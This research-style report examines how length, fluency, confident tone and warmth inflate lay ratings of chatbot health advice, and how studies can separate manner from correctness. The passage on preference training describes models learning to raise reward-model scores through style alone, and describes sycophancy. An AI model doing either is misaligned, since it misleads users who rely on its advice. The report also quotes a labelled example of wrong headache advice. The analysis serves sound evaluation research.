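# How length, fluency, confident tone and warmth raise lay ratings of AI advice

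## Lay ratings of AI advice and how manner can inflate them

Many people now ask chatbots for health, legal and financial advice, and lay raters often judge the answers. Lay raters are people without professional training in the field of the advice who score answers or pick the better of two. They can readily see how an answer reads but usually cannot tell whether it is right, so the length, fluency, confidence or warmth of the writing can raise a score that other people will later take as evidence of good advice.

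Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 adults a chatbot's reply about a headache with disturbed vision, which can be a sign of something serious. The chatbot replied, "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration. Try resting and drinking more water." This advice is easy to follow and gives the reader something to do. The two researchers labelled it wrong, but no clinician checked their label. Forty-one participants agreed that the advice was accurate, 48 disagreed and the rest were neutral.

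Doubtful answers can score a good deal better than that. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had four physicians grade 150 answers by GPT-3, by now a very old model, and then showed a selection to 96 online participants alongside answers by real doctors, without naming the source. The answers that the physicians had put in the low-accuracy group averaged 4.06 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 3.85 for willingness to follow the advice. The doctors' answers averaged 3.85 and 3.68, though neither difference was statistically significant. ("Low accuracy" is a loose label here. An answer could earn it with mostly "maybe" grades and no outright "no".)

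High ratings for bad answers don't by themselves show that manner raised the ratings. In this study the AI answers were, if anything, slightly shorter than the doctors', and the two did not differ significantly on a standard readability formula. Participants still said they understood the AI answers better. The writing or the content may have helped, but comparing different answers by different writers can't separate the two effects.

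### What raters are asked to do

Most studies use Likert scales, numbered scales running from, say, "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The questions vary more than the scales do. Shekar and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed that a response was "trustworthy" and "complete and satisfactory", then told them to imagine asking their own doctor the question and to rate whether they would follow the advice. Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024), in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, asked German patients to give one to five stars for how empathetic or friendly an answer was and for whether it would have helped them. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) used a nine-point scale to measure willingness to act on legal advice.

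Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies and found two approaches to measuring empathy. One is the Consultation and Relational Empathy measure, which has ten items, on topics such as listening and understanding, and gives a total score between 10 and 50. The other is a single five-point question. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* asked participants to rate "empathy or bedside manner" this way, along with the quality of the information and how much they trusted it, partly to replicate Ayers and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT with physicians.

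A lay rating labelled "accuracy" deserves some suspicion. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues asked 191 caregivers of children to rate GPT-4o's answers on eight dimensions. They had first removed every dimension that takes medical expertise to judge, such as agreement with clinical guidelines, but they kept "accuracy", defined as the perceived correctness of the response. Perceived correctness is reasonable to measure, but it shows only how correct the answers seemed to the caregivers.

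The other common method is to have raters choose between two answers. Raters then don't have to agree on what a 4 means, and the method helps when scores bunch together, as they did in Huang and colleagues' study, where the median was 4 out of 5 on every dimension. But a choice doesn't show how much raters prefer one answer, why they prefer it, or whether either answer is good.

Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of nearly identical chats about a cold, a child's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots reached the same correct diagnosis, but one followed clinical guidelines and the other prescribed what local doctors often give, such as antibiotics for the cold. When asked whose advice they would accept, a majority of participants chose the chatbot that over-prescribed.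 Manner can hardly explain this, since the chats read almost alike. Participants preferred the wrong advice because it matched their expectations of treatment, so lay ratings can be wrong for reasons unrelated to style.

### Why lay readers usually cannot check

Checking AI advice can require medical knowledge, as an example from Armbruster and colleagues shows. Gallstones larger than three centimetres carry a higher risk of later cancer, so an answer that leaves this out may steer a patient away from treatment. The fact is in public guidelines, but a patient would have to know to look for it.

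In their study, specialists marked 16 of ChatGPT's 100 answers as potentially harmful and gave those answers lower scores for correctness (3.84 out of 5, against 4.62 for the others) and for usefulness. Patients rated the 16 just as highly as the rest. This result is limited, however, because only one of three specialists objected in 15 of the 16 cases, so most of these answers were disputable rather than clearly harmful. The study also didn't ask patients about correctness or harm.

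*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast when whole chatbots are compared. Five physicians and ten lay people rated three chatbots' answers to 30 real patient questions. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the chatbots, while the lay ratings were favourable for all three and differed little. The evidence is thin because there were only ten lay raters, most of them young women in Europe. The comparison is also limited because physicians rated accuracy and potential harm, while lay people rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how actionable the advice was.

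Readers can sometimes look up the claims in AI advice. However, *When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026), a conceptual paper without data of its own, points out that a chatbot can mix well-supported, poorly supported and made-up statements in one smooth paragraph. The reader then has to work out which claims need checking, and may lack the time, the vocabulary or access to the journals. A rater who rates ten answers in one sitting has even less reason to try.

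Sincerely caring about accuracy doesn't help people much either. Before seeing any answers, the caregivers in Huang and colleagues' study put accuracy and credibility at the top of their priorities and style and warmth near the bottom. But in their later ratings, perceived usefulness predicted overall satisfaction best, followed by thoroughness, and readability and style predicted it about as well as perceived accuracy did. These are associations among one person's scores for the same answer, so a reader who was generally pleased with an answer could produce some of them by scoring it higher on everything. Still, the caregivers' stated priorities were a poor guide to which qualities went with satisfaction.

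### The four surface cues

A surface cue is a feature of how an answer is written that can change without affecting whether the answer is correct. This report covers four: length, fluency, confident tone and warmth. They are easier to tell apart when the advice itself stays the same, for example "See a doctor today about this headache."

Length means an answer's word count and any padding that raises it without adding advice, such as restating the question, giving general background or repeating a point. In an answer about a headache, a paragraph on how common headaches are adds length without changing the advice, while a list of warning signs adds both length and substance.

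Fluency is a property of the text and covers grammar, spelling, smooth sentences, orderly layout and professional-sounding vocabulary. Processing fluency is how easy the text feels to read. Professional-sounding vocabulary can make a text more fluent but harder to read, as in "seek prompt evaluation of your cephalalgia."

Confident tone means firm statements and clear verdicts with little hedging (wording that signals uncertainty, such as "probably" or "I am not sure"). For example, "You need to see a doctor today" is more confident than "it might be worth seeing a doctor today". The term covers only how confident the wording sounds, which may be a good or poor guide to how likely the advice is to be right.

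Warmth is wording that conveys care, friendliness or validation of the reader's feelings, such as "That sounds frightening, and it makes sense that you're worried." It is easy to confuse with sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. If a chatbot tells a reader they can skip the doctor because that is what they hope to hear, it has changed the content of the advice and not only its manner.

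### Inflation and discrimination

Two quantities describe how a surface cue affects ratings. Inflation is how much the cue raises a rating when the answer's substance and correctness stay fixed. Discrimination is how much higher raters score correct answers than incorrect ones. The numbers below are invented mean ratings, on a seven-point scale, of one correct and one incorrect answer, each in a plain version and a styled version with the same substance.

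| Invented ratings | Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain wording | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Styled wording | 5.6 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Inflation | 0.6 | 0.9 | |

The styling raises the correct answer's rating by 0.6 points and the incorrect answer's by 0.9, an average of 0.75. Because the incorrect answer gains more, the gap between the two ratings shrinks from 1.0 to 0.7.

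The shrinking gap between the ratings of correct and incorrect answers can do more harm than the general rise in ratings. If styling added exactly 0.75 to every rating, equally styled answers would keep their ranking, and an analyst who knew the size of the increase could subtract it. But subtracting the average increase does not restore the gap. Suppose that individual scores scatter independently around these means in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The incorrect answer then outscores the correct one about 24% of the time in plain wording and about 31% in styled wording. Anyone who uses the ratings to choose between styled answers therefore makes more mistakes, even after correcting the average.

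The general rise in ratings also does harm when readers compare answers in different styles. The styled incorrect answer (4.9) is rated above the plain correct one (5.0) about 47% of the time. A reader who acts on any answer rated above 4.5 would also follow both styled answers, but only the correct one if both were plainly worded.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a smaller credibility gap between true and false health texts when they were presented as a chatbot conversation than as an online article. They gave 405 people in Poland the same two true and two false texts in one of these formats or as a forum post. On a five-point scale, true texts were rated 0.99 higher than false ones in the article format, but only 0.53 higher in the chatbot format. Nearly all of the difference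 came from the false texts, whose ratings rose from 2.17 to 2.56. The average across all texts rose by a statistically insignificant 0.15, so comparing only averages would have missed the effect. The gap was even smaller in the forum format, at 0.37, which counts against any explanation specific to AI. The formats also differed in several ways (the article had a photograph, for instance), so the result can't be attributed to length, fluency, confident tone or warmth.

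How well lay people tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice varies a lot between studies. Denecke and Gabarron's participants trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice on a seven-point scale, and accuracy was the best predictor of trust in that study. Shekar and colleagues' participants rated low-accuracy answers only 0.2 points below high-accuracy ones on a five-point trust scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results probably differ because the errors did. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI write wrong replies on request, and some were crude, such as the claim that heartburn is never dangerous. The errors in Shekar and colleagues' study were ones GPT-3 made while trying to answer.

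### When a cue is also a merit

A fair objection is that much of this treats good communication as a defect. Longer answers often contain more information, and clear writing helps people understand what to do. The confidence heuristic, the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, may work tolerably well in ordinary life, because advisers who know the subject often have less need to hedge. Kindness is part of good care whether or not it makes anyone better informed. In one study that Richter and colleagues reviewed, patients who received pathology reports simplified by GPT-4 scored 7.98 out of 10 for comprehension, against 5.23 with the originals. It would be unreasonable to call a higher rating for the simpler report an error.

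A cue such as warmth can even lead raters to the better source. In Armbruster and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's answers were friendlier than those of the human experts on the website, and specialists also judged them more correct, at 4.51 against 3.55 out of 5. Patients who trusted the friendlier source would have done well on average. But warmth would not have helped them identify the potentially harmful answers among ChatGPT's, because patients found those as empathetic as the rest.

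Whether a surface cue misleads depends on what the rating is for and whether the cue is associated with correctness among the answers being compared. If warm wording raises a score for empathy, the scale is working as intended. But if it raises a score that a hospital or an AI company reads as evidence of sound advice, and the advice hasn't changed, the score is misleading by that amount. These cues also don't always raise ratings. The caregivers in Huang and colleagues' study complained most often about excessive length, and some said that sympathy from a machine made them trust the information less.

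### How ratings shape the chatbot

Ratings matter beyond the survey because AI developers also use them to train models. Preference training adjusts a language model to produce answers people prefer. Usually, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they like better. The developer uses many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The comparisons record which answer won, but usually not why. If raters lean towards longer or more confident answers when they can't tell which is correct, the reward model can learn to use length or confidence to predict the winner. The language model can then get higher scores by changing its manner without improving its advice. A cue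 that misled a few hundred raters could therefore affect answers that millions of people read. Sycophancy can arise in the same way if people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

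## Designing a study that separates manner from correctness

To measure how much of a rating comes from manner, a researcher has to change how an answer is written without changing the advice. The simplest complete design has four answers to each question: a correct and an incorrect one, each in a plain and a styled version. Each rater reads only one of the four per question, because people who see two versions of the same advice can guess what the study is about. With 24 questions, each rater would read 24 answers in random order, six of each kind, and the version shown for a given question would vary between raters.

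Most studies of AI advice do only part of this, and what they leave out limits what their results can show.

### Which question to ask

The best question to ask raters is "Is this advice correct?", because the right answer stays the same when only the manner changes. "How good is this answer?" is a poor choice because a rater can reasonably call a kinder or clearer version better. "Would you follow this advice?" is closer to measuring what people do, but kind wording may make readers more willing to follow the advice without changing what they believe.

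Questions about the rater's next step can be ambiguous too. Shekar and colleagues asked participants whether they would seek medical attention after reading an answer. A high score means that the participant would follow an answer that recommended seeing a doctor, but would not follow one that recommended rest at home. Naming the recommended action would be clearer, as in "Would you stay at home, as this answer suggests?"

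Ratings on several scales may not measure separate qualities. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, each participant scored one answer for empathy, quality, trust and two kinds of general approval. Among participants who believed a chatbot had written the answer, ChatGPT's answers outscored the physicians' by 0.97 points for empathy, 0.84 for quality and 0.82 for trust, all on five-point scales. When the gaps are this similar, the answers may differ in every respect, or raters may have formed one overall impression and reported it on all five scales.

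The study in Bangalore by Raghunath and colleagues is a clearer case of one judgement influencing another. Their two chatbots differed only in the treatment they recommended, and the researchers swapped the rest of the dialogue between them. Some participants still described the over-prescribing chatbot as "more empathetic" or "more understanding and trustworthy". These were free comments from a few people, but they show that content can change what readers say about manner, as well as manner changing what they say about content.

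It is easy to read too much into a correlation between two scales. Pfeiffer-Grötz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Quality and Empathy of Responses Provided by AI and Dentists*, had ChatGPT 3.5 and three dentists answer ten common patient questions in four short sentences each. Fifty patients rated the answers for empathy, and 30 other dentists rated their professional quality. The answers' average scores on the two scales correlated at about 0.81. The researchers suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the rating of another. Patients may well have taken a clear, competent answer for a caring one.

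But different people rated empathy and quality in that study, so the correlation can't come from one person's general impression. It may come largely from the difference between ChatGPT and the dentists. On the four-point scales, ChatGPT averaged 3.23 for empathy and 3.50 for quality, while the dentists' averages on both were between 1.73 and 2.21. Ten answers that score high on both scales and 30 that score low on both will produce a strong correlation however the raters reached their scores. To test for a halo effect, a researcher could ask some people for both ratings and others for only one. If the correlation is much higher when the same people give both, their judgment of one quality is affecting their judgment of the other.

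### Who decides what is correct

The standard of correctness has to come from outside the lay raters, and the researcher should set it before collecting any ratings. Experts usually supply it, though the law may settle a tax or tenancy question. Experts may also respond to style, so they should grade answers without knowing who wrote them and, where possible, from a bare list of each answer's claims.

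Errors in the expert grades make lay raters look worse at telling good advice from bad than they are. Suppose a fifth of the answers graded "correct" are really incorrect, and a fifth of those graded "incorrect" are really correct. The two groups' mean ratings then move closer together, and the measured discrimination is only 60% of the true figure. The data can't show whether the grades or the raters are at fault. Disagreement among the experts is a warning sign of grading errors, so a study should report how often they agreed and check whether the result changes without the disputed answers.

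Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero used a fact-checking service's verdicts to decide which texts were true. They point out that one of their two "true" texts, on warm foot baths for fever, rests on limited evidence. A participant who sensibly doubted it would have counted as failing to recognise the truth.

### How to write matched pairs

It helps if the writer first lists the substance of the advice (the likely diagnosis, what to do and how soon, any doses, warning signs and exceptions) and then writes both versions from that list. Someone else then tries to reconstruct the list from each version. An expert who doesn't know the purpose of the study should also grade both. If the grades differ, the rewrite changed more than the manner. A few lay readers can say what they think they should do after reading each version. If more of them think they can wait a week when they read the warm version,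 the warmth has changed the message.

Language models make rewriting easy, but they often change more than instructed. *RATE* (2024), a method for measuring how reward models respond to a feature of an answer, addresses this by rewriting twice. A language model first changes one feature of an answer, such as its sentiment, and then rewrites the result to change that feature back. If the first rewrite had altered nothing else, the twice-rewritten answers should score like the originals.

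The same check works with human raters. Suppose a plain answer scores 5.0, its warm rewrite scores 5.6, and a rewrite of that warm version back into a plain style scores 5.2. The warm version scores 0.6 higher than the original, but 0.2 of that came from the rewriting itself. The 0.4 difference between the two rewrites is a better estimate of warmth's effect, as long as both rewrites have similar side effects.

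This care is necessary because readers find advice more credible simply when it matches what they already expect. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment, one whose plan was published beforehand, with 1,502 US adults. Participants read conversations about lowering cholesterol and about chest discomfort. Half saw the advice most people would expect, such as going to hospital at once for the chest discomfort. The others saw advice that the researchers classed as accurate but counterintuitive, such as treating acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely.

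The expected advice scored 3.46 out of 5 for credibility and the counterintuitive advice 3.12. The difference was 0.48 for chest discomfort and 0.20 for cholesterol. The preregistered hypotheses didn't cover this comparison. Ordinary caution may explain some of the larger difference, since a needless trip to hospital does far less harm than a missed heart attack. Still, if one version in a matched pair contains slightly more expected advice, that can raise its rating, and the analyst will attribute the rise to style.

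An added explanation can have an even larger effect. In the Bangalore study, 54% of the first 100 participants preferred the over-prescribing chatbot, choosing it in at least two of three cases, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Raghunath and colleagues then showed 100 other people the same chatbot beside one that put a sentence of explanation before its guideline advice, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. This time 85% preferred the guideline advice. An experiment on length could easily include such a sentence in its "long" version. That version would then also contain more substance, so its higher rating would be weak evidence about the effect of length.

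If researchers can't rewrite the answers, they can statistically adjust the ratings for length, as some public chatbot rankings do, but it is hard to separate padding from useful detail this way.

### Whether to include wrong answers

A study with only correct answers can measure inflation for those answers but not discrimination, and it may miss the harmful part of an effect. In Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's experiment, the true texts averaged 3.17 as an article, 3.09 as a chatbot conversation and 3.20 as a forum post, differences that chance could easily produce. With only these texts, the two researchers would have found no effect of format, because the effect appeared only in the false texts.

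Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that using only wrong answers causes a different problem. Someone may give false claims low ratings because they distrust everything they read. A warning that makes people doubt true and false claims equally will then look successful, although it has not helped anyone tell them apart. They recommend discrimination, which they call "discernment", as the main outcome. The researcher should then examine ratings of true and false content separately to see which moved.

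This measure also contains a value judgement, that believing one false claim is exactly as bad as believing one true claim is good. That may be wrong for medical advice, since believing that chest pain is harmless can be far more dangerous than doubting a good tip about heartburn. Guay and colleagues advise researchers to choose any other weighting before they see the data.

Wrong answers should also be about as familiar to readers as the right ones. Participants in the Polish experiment rated the false texts as more novel than the true ones (4.54 against 3.75 on a seven-point scale), and people who found the texts more novel tended to trust them less. So some of their apparent skill at spotting falsehoods may have been suspicion of anything unfamiliar. When the wrong advice is what people expect, such as antibiotics for a cold, the same bias makes readers look worse at spotting errors. If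 a study has this problem, discrimination between right and wrong answers will vary widely from question to question and depend on how expected the advice was. A separate group of readers can rate how expected each answer is before the study.

Writing a correct and an incorrect answer to every question avoids another weakness of that experiment, whose two true and two false texts each covered a different topic. The cue also has to appear equally often in correct and incorrect answers, unlike tone in Denecke and Gabarron's 15 scenarios. Because participants see bad advice, researchers should tell them at the end which answers were wrong and why, as Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero did.

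### Whether to show the source

The stated source of advice can affect its credibility as much as its content does. Landrum and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from a human nurse, others that it came from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and the rest that it came from ChatGPT. Credibility averaged 3.53 for the nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The human label raised credibility about as much as giving expected rather than counterintuitive advice did.

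If answers in different styles are labeled as coming from different sources, the analyst can't separate the effect of style from the effect of the label. Hiding the source doesn't fully solve this, because raters may guess it. A warm answer might seem more human and gain credibility for that reason. For a study meant to inform decisions about chatbots, the best choice is usually to tell every rater, truthfully, that a chatbot wrote all the answers.

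To test whether the author label changes the effect of manner, a researcher has to vary the two independently. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* did this by varying the actual author and the stated author separately. Labeling an answer as a physician's raised its empathy rating by 0.25 points when a physician had written it and by 0.35 points when ChatGPT had. ChatGPT's answers rated higher than physicians' under both labels.

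That study also shows how attention checks can bias a sample. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't identify the answer's supposed author, along with people who failed other checks. In the final sample, 978 participants had read that a physician wrote the answer and only 476 that a chatbot did. If the groups started out equal, people in the chatbot condition failed far more often, and those who remained may differ from the others in attentiveness or views about AI. Uneven group sizes after exclusions are a reason to repeat the analysis with everyone included.

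### Whom to recruit

Most studies recruit people online and ask them to imagine being the patient. Actual patients may judge differently, and the strongest sign of this comes from *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 4,257 message consultations between cancer patients and oncologists in China and had GPT-4 answer the same patient messages. Twenty people in treatment for cancer, all of whom had messaged oncologists before, then rated both sets of answers.

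For requests to explain symptoms or test results, the patient panel found about 77.5% of both GPT-4's and the physicians' answers at least moderately trustworthy. For requests for a treatment decision, the figure was 51% for GPT-4 and 93% for the physicians. Three oncologists graded those same treatment answers and rated 97% of GPT-4's and 98% of the physicians' as fully accurate. The oncologists also found GPT-4 more empathetic than the physicians on these decisions, but the patients gave it a median empathy score of 2 out of 5, against 4 for the physicians.

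This counts against any general rule that lay people overtrust chatbots. It doesn't show that patients are unaffected by manner, because the answers also differed in content. GPT-4 saw only the patient's side of each conversation, so it missed what the physician had asked or explained. The patients also found its treatment answers less complete. Each of the 20 patients judged more than 400 consultations, so the study's many ratings reflect the views of only a few people.

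Results can also depend on which lay people are in the sample. In the first phase of the Bangalore study, 64% of participants with a university degree preferred the guideline advice, compared with 28% of those with no schooling beyond grade 12. Sampling only graduates would have suggested that people favour correct advice. Landrum and colleagues found that people who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as somewhat more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but found no such link for ChatGPT. Researchers should therefore recruit people like those who will use the advice, record their education and experience, and check whether the effect of the cue differs between groups.

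### The basic analysis

The standard tool for such data is a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for the fact that each rater scores several answers and each question gets scores from several raters. In its simplest form it is:

rating = b0 + b1 × styled + b2 × correct + b3 × styled × correct + rater + question + noise

Here "styled" is 1 for a styled answer and 0 for a plain one, and "correct" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The invented ratings used earlier to explain inflation and discrimination give these coefficients:

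| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b0 | 4.0 | Mean rating of a plain, incorrect answer |
| b1 | 0.9 | Inflation for incorrect answers |
| b2 | 1.0 | Discrimination when answers are plain |
| b3 | −0.3 | Change in discrimination when answers are styled |

The interaction, b3, measures whether the cue makes raters worse at telling good advice from bad. In Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's data, the corresponding figure for switching from the article format to the chatbot format is about −0.46.

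With this coding, b1 is the effect of style on incorrect answers only, not the average effect. If the analyst codes each feature as −½ and +½ instead, b1 becomes the average inflation (0.75) and b2 the average discrimination (0.85), while b3 stays at −0.3. If a paper reports "the effect of style" without giving the coding, readers cannot tell which effect it is.

The "rater" and "question" terms are random effects, which means the model treats the raters and questions as samples from larger populations and estimates how much they vary. Some raters score every answer generously, and some questions get high ratings whatever the answer. The effect of the cue can also vary, so the model should normally let b1 differ between raters and between questions, and b2 and b3 as well where the data allow.

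Ignoring the variation between questions makes results look more certain than they are. Suppose the true effect of warmth varies across health questions with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A study with four questions then has a standard error of at least 0.25 for the average effect, even with a million raters, because the four questions may be unusual. With 25 questions, the minimum is 0.10. Wolsiefer warns, in a paper on psychological tests, that an analysis that ignores variation between test items supports conclusions only about those exact items, and that its "significant" findings may not replicate with comparable items.

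Two more problems affect the interaction in particular. The first is that ratings can't go above the top of the scale. If correct answers already average 4.5 out of 5, style can't raise them much, so b3 comes out negative even when style affects raters' opinions of both kinds of answer equally. A wider scale helps, as does a version of the model for ordered categories. The second problem is sample size. In a balanced design, the standard error of b3 is twice that of the average inflation, so detecting the drop of 0.3 in the example would take about 25 times as many ratings as detecting the average inflation of 0.75. A nonsignificant interaction in a small study is therefore weak evidence that there is no interaction.

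### A worked case

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (NEJM AI, 2025), a study of GPT-3 answers, Shekar and colleagues made several of these choices well, but the study also illustrates the drawbacks of the others. The 150 patient questions and the doctors' replies came from HealthTap, an online health service. Four physicians graded GPT-3's answers separately for accuracy and completeness, so a correct but incomplete answer didn't have to lose marks for accuracy.

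The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy, based on their grades. (The paper gives two versions of the sorting rule, which disagree about an answer with three yeses and one no.) They then selected 30 question-and-answer pairs with high-accuracy AI answers, 30 with low-accuracy AI answers and 30 with doctors' answers. In each of three experiments, about 100 people recruited online read ten of these pairs.

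The first experiment, with 98 participants after exclusions, tested whether people could tell who had written an answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, about the same as guessing, and were roughly as confident when wrong as when right.

The trust ratings quoted earlier come from the second experiment, whose 96 participants didn't know the source. Most of the figures below are mean agreement on a five-point scale.

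| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Average number of words | 43.6 | 40.0 | 46.9 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 20.8 | 30.4 | 24.6 |

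Participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers significantly more than the doctors' answers. The gap between high- and low-accuracy answers was not significant, but participants may still have been able to tell them apart. The reported p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.13, so the true gap could be anything from about zero, meaning no discrimination, to 0.45 points, a fair amount.

Word count did not differ significantly between the groups, so length can't easily explain the higher trust in AI answers. Reading ease and sentiment (how positive or negative the words were) did not differ significantly either, and the paper treats these results as having controlled for language. That goes too far, because the reading-ease formula uses only syllable counts and sentence length. It misses the misspellings and garbled openings in some of the doctors' replies, so fluency remains a plausible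 explanation.

The comparison of high- and low-accuracy answers has a different weakness. Each AI answer belonged to only one group, so the two groups covered different questions. GPT-3 may have done better on simple questions, and people might trust any answer to a simple question more. The researchers included random effects for participants and question-and-answer pairs, which account for chance variation in the questions they drew but not for a systematic difference in difficulty between the groups.

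In the third experiment, 100 people saw the answers labelled as written by a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. Trust in the high-accuracy AI answers was 4.55 with the doctor label and 4.10 with either of the others. The label had no significant effect on the low-accuracy answers. The researchers concluded that a trusted source and an accurate answer reinforce each other, but they report no test of that interaction. An effect can easily be significant in one group and not in another even when its true size is the same in both.

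The researchers also checked their standard of correctness. The original four physicians had known that they were grading AI answers. When three of them also graded the doctors' replies, again knowing the source, they rated the AI answers significantly less accurate than the doctors' replies. Six other physicians who didn't know the source saw no significant difference. Since different people did the grading, the label may not be the whole reason. But if knowing the source made the original graders harsher, some sound answers ended up in the low-accuracy group, which would have narrowed the gap in lay trust.

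The age of the model limits the results further. GPT-3's answers in the study averaged just over 40 words, while current chatbots usually write much more, make fewer and less obvious errors, and have had far more training on what people like to read. A new version of the study should use a current model and have physicians grade the answers blind. It should also give every question both a correct and an incorrect answer, each in two styles, so that a difference in trust could no longer come from the choice of questions.

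## Testing the effect of length

Length is the easiest surface cue to measure, but it is hard to vary on its own because longer answers usually contain more content. In most studies of AI advice, the longer and shorter answers also had different writers. Two experiments that deliberately varied length suggest that readers who can't judge the content agree more with longer text, though neither used health, legal or financial advice.

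### The number of arguments as a cue

Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish between weighing a message's arguments and judging it by a simple rule, such as assuming that a long case is a strong one. Readers tend to weigh the arguments when they care about the topic and know something about it, but may use a simple rule if they lack the motive or the knowledge. Lay raters of medical answers often care about the topic but lack the knowledge, so they may judge an answer by its length.

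Petty and Cacioppo reported evidence of such a rule in 1984. People who seemed to be relying on simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three, according to *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985).

Other results fit this account less well. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), 207 students read an interview in which a university administrator gave either two or six arguments for a proposal, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. The administrator also either praised or insulted undergraduates. Students who expected to discuss the proposal changed their opinions more after reading six arguments, and the administrator's likability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss something else were influenced by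 likability but not by the number of arguments. The extra arguments therefore persuaded the readers with more reason to be careful, who may have found six reasons better than two. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three and found no significant overall effect of the number.

Adding arguments changes a message's substance as well as its length. Wood and colleagues came closer to isolating length by giving 120 students three arguments against protecting the environment, each written in about 80 or 160 words. The longer versions had more detail but made essentially the same points, and readers in a pretest found them about as strong and as easy to understand as the shorter ones. The researchers had already estimated each student's knowledge by counting the relevant facts and personal experiences the student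 could list in a few minutes.

Students who listed the fewest items scored 3.9 on a 15-point scale of opposition to environmental protection after the short version and 5.4 after the long one. Students who listed the most scored 3.4 after the short version and 3.5 after the long one. This is weak evidence that length mattered more to the less knowledgeable students, because the test of that difference was not statistically significant.

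When asked, the least knowledgeable students could tell strong arguments from weak ones, rating them 10.5 and 6.4 out of 15 for validity. But they agreed no more with the strong message than with the weak one. Length also influenced the more knowledgeable students. Students as a whole rated the speaker about 0.9 points more expert after the longer version, and the difference was largest among those who knew the most.

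### Doctors' short replies and ChatGPT's long ones

In early comparisons of chatbots with doctors, the chatbots' answers were much longer. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took 195 questions from the public that verified doctors had answered on a Reddit forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. The doctors' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211. Raters preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. On five-point scales, they gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 4.13 for quality, against 3.26 for the doctors', and 3.65 for empathy, against 2.15.

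These raters were licensed health professionals who had co-authored the paper, so the study doesn't directly measure how lay people rate advice. But even experts can prefer an answer that they rate lower for quality. One person asked about a headache and sore neck after running into a metal bar. The doctor replied with a bare list of eight warning signs and told the person to rush to the emergency room if any of them developed in the next 24 hours. The three raters scored this reply higher for quality than ChatGPT's (4.67 against 4.33), but all three preferred ChatGPT's much longer answer, which they also found far more empathetic.

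Ayers and colleagues checked whether length explained the overall result by looking at the doctors' longer replies. Raters preferred ChatGPT in 71.4% of evaluations when the doctor's reply was longer than the median, and in 62.0% when it was among the longest quarter. The doctors' share of wins therefore rose from about 21% overall to 38% for their longest replies.

ChatGPT's answers still got higher ratings, but this check didn't compare answers of equal length. A doctor's reply needed only about 62 words to reach the longest quarter, while three quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168. The doctors' improvement also may not be due to length, because those who wrote more may have thought harder about the question. The researchers warn that raters may have mistaken length for empathy.

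### Length and lay ratings of health answers

In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 30 lay people to rate their satisfaction with AI and clinician replies to real messages from patients at Stanford. The AI replies averaged 3.96 out of 5 and the clinicians' replies 3.05. The AI replies were also nearly six times as long, at 1,471 characters compared with 254.

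To see whether length mattered within each group, the researchers calculated a standardised coefficient, the number of standard deviations satisfaction rises when length rises by one standard deviation. The coefficient was 0.23 for the clinicians' replies and 0.10 for the AI replies, where it was not statistically significant.

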